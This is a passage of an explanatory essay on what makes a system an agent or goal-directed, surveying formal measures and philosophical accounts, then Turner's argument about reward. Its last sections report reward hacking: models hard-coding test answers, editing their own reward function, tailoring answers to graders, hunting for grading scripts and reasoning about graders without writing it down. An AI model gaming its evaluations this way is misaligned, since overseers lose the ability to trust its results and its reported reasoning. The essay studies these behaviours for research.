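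Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replies that this is only what psychologists already call goal-directed control. A lightly trained rat that stops pressing a lever for spoiled pellets has it too. Dung suggests that acting for reasons in the fuller sense may require a system to recognise its reasons as reasons, reflect on them, and accept or reject them. Dung also doubts that agency is a single property. A system can have more or less of five things: goals, autonomy, direct influence on the world, the ability to plan, and the ability to act for reasons. So a game-playing program might plan well even though it can affect only a virtual world.

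*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) takes the stricter view that an agent must be able to make counterfactual models of what its actions bring about, representing what would happen if it did one thing or another. A plain Q-learner fails this test because it has no model. Butlin's planner with a ready-made model would presumably pass without having learned anything, and so would the swampman. The Sokoban agent, which learned what pushing a box does, would plausibly pass too.

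This view fits the ordinary idea of a goal better than Butlin's does, because someone who wants coffee usually has some idea of what would produce it. But it needs a standard for how much of a model is enough. A Q-learner that stores the record "going on from S led to M" and replays it has at least a rudimentary model.

### Intentions without planning

Other writers think that behaviour can be intentional without a model. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, compare model-free learners with what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, the fast, effortless side of human thinking. System 2 is slow and analytical. People do many things intentionally without deliberating, and Ashton and Franklin see no reason to treat a trained policy differently just because it responds at once. They warn that psychologists disagree about whether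 the mind has two such systems.

Ashton and Franklin test the idea against a definition from the legal philosopher Antony Duff. Someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want it, believe the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a reward for the result can stand in for wanting it. If training made an action more likely because it tended to produce the result, the policy contains something like the belief and acts on it.

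Ashton and Franklin admit that "belief" may be going too far for a system that cannot predict what its action will do. Another test, from Duff, is whether the person would regard the action as a failure if the result did not follow. A learner with value estimates could meet a version of this test, since a result can fall short of its estimate. Ashton and Franklin conclude that a model-free learner can perhaps be called intentional only when considered together with the environment that trained it.

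Human habits support only part of this argument. Ashton and Franklin draw on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who accepts that habitual actions can be intentional, but only if the person formed a relevant conscious intention at some point. For example, someone who drives to work out of habit once decided to take the job. Nothing in a model-free learner's training corresponds to that decision. Reward is also a doubtful substitute for wanting, because the CoinRun agents received rewards only for the coin but learned to run to the end of the level.

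### The probability that something has a goal

In what Dennett calls the intentional stance, we treat a system as if it had beliefs and desires and chose its actions rationally. He thinks this is justified when it helps us predict the system's behaviour. This approach does not require us to say what a goal consists of.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this idea into a calculation. They compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A device responds to its inputs according to some rule, while an agent acts, more or less reliably, to achieve some goal. If the observer starts by considering the two equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

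$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the goals the observer considers, and $M_d$ is its probability averaged over the possible devices.

Three informal examples from Dennett illustrate the comparison. Newton's laws easily predict the curve of a falling stone, while a desire to reach the ground doesn't explain why the stone follows that particular curve. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room at the right temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a program that plays Go. Orseau and colleagues point out that even the original AlphaGo's move-choosing network, used without search, is much easier to describe as trying to win than by listing its connection strengths.

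They then tried the method on a triangle moving around a small maze with four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to what was directly in front of it, while an agent wanted to reach one of the balloons. The triangle's movements gave these results:

| Movement | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
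| Going straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The roundabout route to the blue balloon is strong evidence of a goal because a simple reactive device would have been very unlikely to get there. On the random path, neither explanation predicts the movements well, though the device explanation fits slightly better.

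On another path, the triangle seemed to be heading for one balloon and then went to another. The better explanation of this same path depended on what the observer assumed about agents. A device was overwhelmingly better if the observer assumed that an agent keeps the same goal throughout, but an agent was overwhelmingly better if the observer allowed for changes of goal.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

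MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also build on Dennett's idea, but they measure the degree to which a system is goal-directed. They start with a utility function $U$, which gives each outcome a number according to how desirable it is. They then ask how much better one can predict the system's choices by assuming that it is pursuing $U$ than by guessing at random. When each choice has $n$ options, the measure is

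$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right)\right]$$

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The system's actual policy is $\pi$, and $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour expected of a system that pursues $U$ with skill $\beta$ and is otherwise as random as possible. For each action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, the formula compares the logarithm of the predicted probability with that of a random guess. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the system's actual behaviour, and the maximum is taken over $\beta$ to find the level of skill that best predicts this behaviour.

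Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. It goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction is then that it has an 80 per cent chance of going towards the cheese, so its score is

$$0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 - \log 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is equally predictable from the cheese.

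MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying all the utilities by the same number doesn't change the score, and that a system always scores 0 for an outcome it can't affect. They also tested the measure in a small grid with a cliff. As they made the goal area larger, the best policy's score for reaching it fell. Many other policies would also have reached the larger area, so reaching it was weaker evidence that a policy was aiming for it.

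The measure doesn't separate agents from classifiers. A perfect version of AlexNet would score log 1,000, or about 6.9, for producing the correct label. That is ten times the score of a mouse that always finds its cheese, but only because AlexNet chooses from 1,000 labels and the mouse from two directions. In Butlin's terms, the measure shows that outputs meet a standard, but not whether the standard comes from a function or a goal.

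It also depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. If the outcome is the system's own actions, any system that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the highest possible score, since one can always invent a utility function that rewards exactly what it does. A goal that predicts behaviour well in familiar conditions may fail to predict it elsewhere. In the original CoinRun levels, the goal of getting the coin would have predicted an agent's route as well as the goal of reaching the end.

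In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) try to measure goal-directedness without choosing a goal in advance. They ask how much more likely a policy is to come from nearly optimizing a randomly chosen reward than from picking a policy at random. In small artificial worlds, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same place, which random policies did more often. Their measure can suggest that a policy is good for something without identifying what.

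### A matter of reference frames

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a common definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system has any of these properties always depends on a reference frame, which is a set of decisions the observer has to make first.

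One such decision is where to draw the boundary between a system and its surroundings. When a person explores with a stick, the stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. If a learning program uses a random number generator to choose its actions, the generator can also count as part of either. Whether a system adapts can also depend on the boundary. A frozen policy responds differently to different inputs, but always in the same way to the same input. Someone who includes the training process within the boundary will say that the system adapts, while someone who considers only the finished network may say that it doesn't.

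Attributing goals is the hardest part, because every behaviour is consistent with some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, and by the same reasoning even a rock could have a goal. To rule out such goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as preferring the goal that is most useful for prediction.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their examples don't support so strong a claim. The triangle's path shows that two reasonable observers can reach opposite conclusions. Once they agree on which goals and devices to compare, however, the calculation gives a definite answer, and some choices are clearly better for some purposes. Assuming that the rock has a goal adds no predictions to those of physics. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest predictive power as one possible way of choosing a frame.

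The table below compares the accounts. Some of the verdicts apply an account to a case that its authors did not discuss.

| Account | Thermostat | Image classifier | Q-learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Not an agent, because it has not learned | Agent, by his conditions | Agent, by his conditions |
| Butlin | Not an agent | Not an agent, because its outputs don't affect its next inputs | Agent |
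| *Agency as a functional kind* | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent, unless it also has a model |
| Orseau and colleagues | Borderline | Depends on whether the observer can state the goal simply | Agent, if a goal explains its behaviour better than a fixed rule |
| MacDermott and colleagues | High score for controlling the temperature | High score for correct labels | High score for reward, once it has learned well |
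| Abel and colleagues | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame |

Dretske himself would have rejected two of the verdicts in his row. He wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because something artificial cannot be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed artificial networks that learn.

### What reward does to a policy

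Even if a trained system has a goal, the goal need not be reward. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner challenged the assumption that it must be, which is easy to make when people describe learners as maximising reward. He calls a system a reward optimiser if it would reliably rather get the reward without doing the task than do the task without getting the reward.

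Turner gives the example of eating pizza with friends. The taste produces a reward in your brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. You may have thought that the pizza shop was nearby, or that it would be fun to see your friends. If you weren't thinking about reward, there was no thought about reward to strengthen. You become more likely to go for pizza, but you don't necessarily come to want the reward signal itself.

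The same holds for a policy-gradient program, the kind of learner Turner had in mind. Reward changes its policy during training, but the policy's only input is the situation, and after training it can run without any reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever led the robot to pick up the rubbish. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it, because nothing in its training has made pressing it a goal.

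One reply is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, so it must favour systems that want reward. Turner answers that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded object is also the only red one, training favours reaching red things just as strongly. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people don't treat that as their only aim.

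Whether his argument holds depends on the type of learner. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, cites an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target of many reinforcement learning algorithms. A program that predicts the reward of every possible plan and picks the highest is clearly aiming at reward, or at its own prediction of it. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical program of roughly this kind. A Q-learner is somewhere in between. It chooses the action with the highest estimate of future reward, but its estimates come from past rewards, so it kept going to a goal after finding it empty.

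### Models that think about their graders

Language models create a further difficulty because they are trained on text about reward before they receive any reward. Turner originally argued that a learner was unlikely to become focused on reward because it would have no thoughts about reward early in training. He later gave up this argument. Pretraining can supply such thoughts, and reward can then strengthen them.

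He still denies that cheating by recent models shows that they seek reward. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he distinguishes finding an unintended way to pass a test from trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. A model that writes the expected answers into its code, instead of solving the programming problem, has found an unintended way to pass. In an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged a model to change its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

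Evidence from 2026 is less reassuring. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated during training about what a grader would probably check and shaped their answers accordingly. On tests designed to reveal such behaviour, versions of OpenAI's o3 targeted the grading process itself in up to a third of attempts, for example by looking for hidden grading scripts. Anthropic also found that a model reasoned about graders without writing that reasoning down. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

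The last result is stronger evidence than anything a model writes about reward, because it shows that a representation of the grader affects what the model does. But it does not show that the model wants reward for its own sake, since satisfying the grader usually goes together with completing the task. To find out which one a model is pursuing, researchers would have to make it choose between completing a task for no reward and getting a reward without completing the task.
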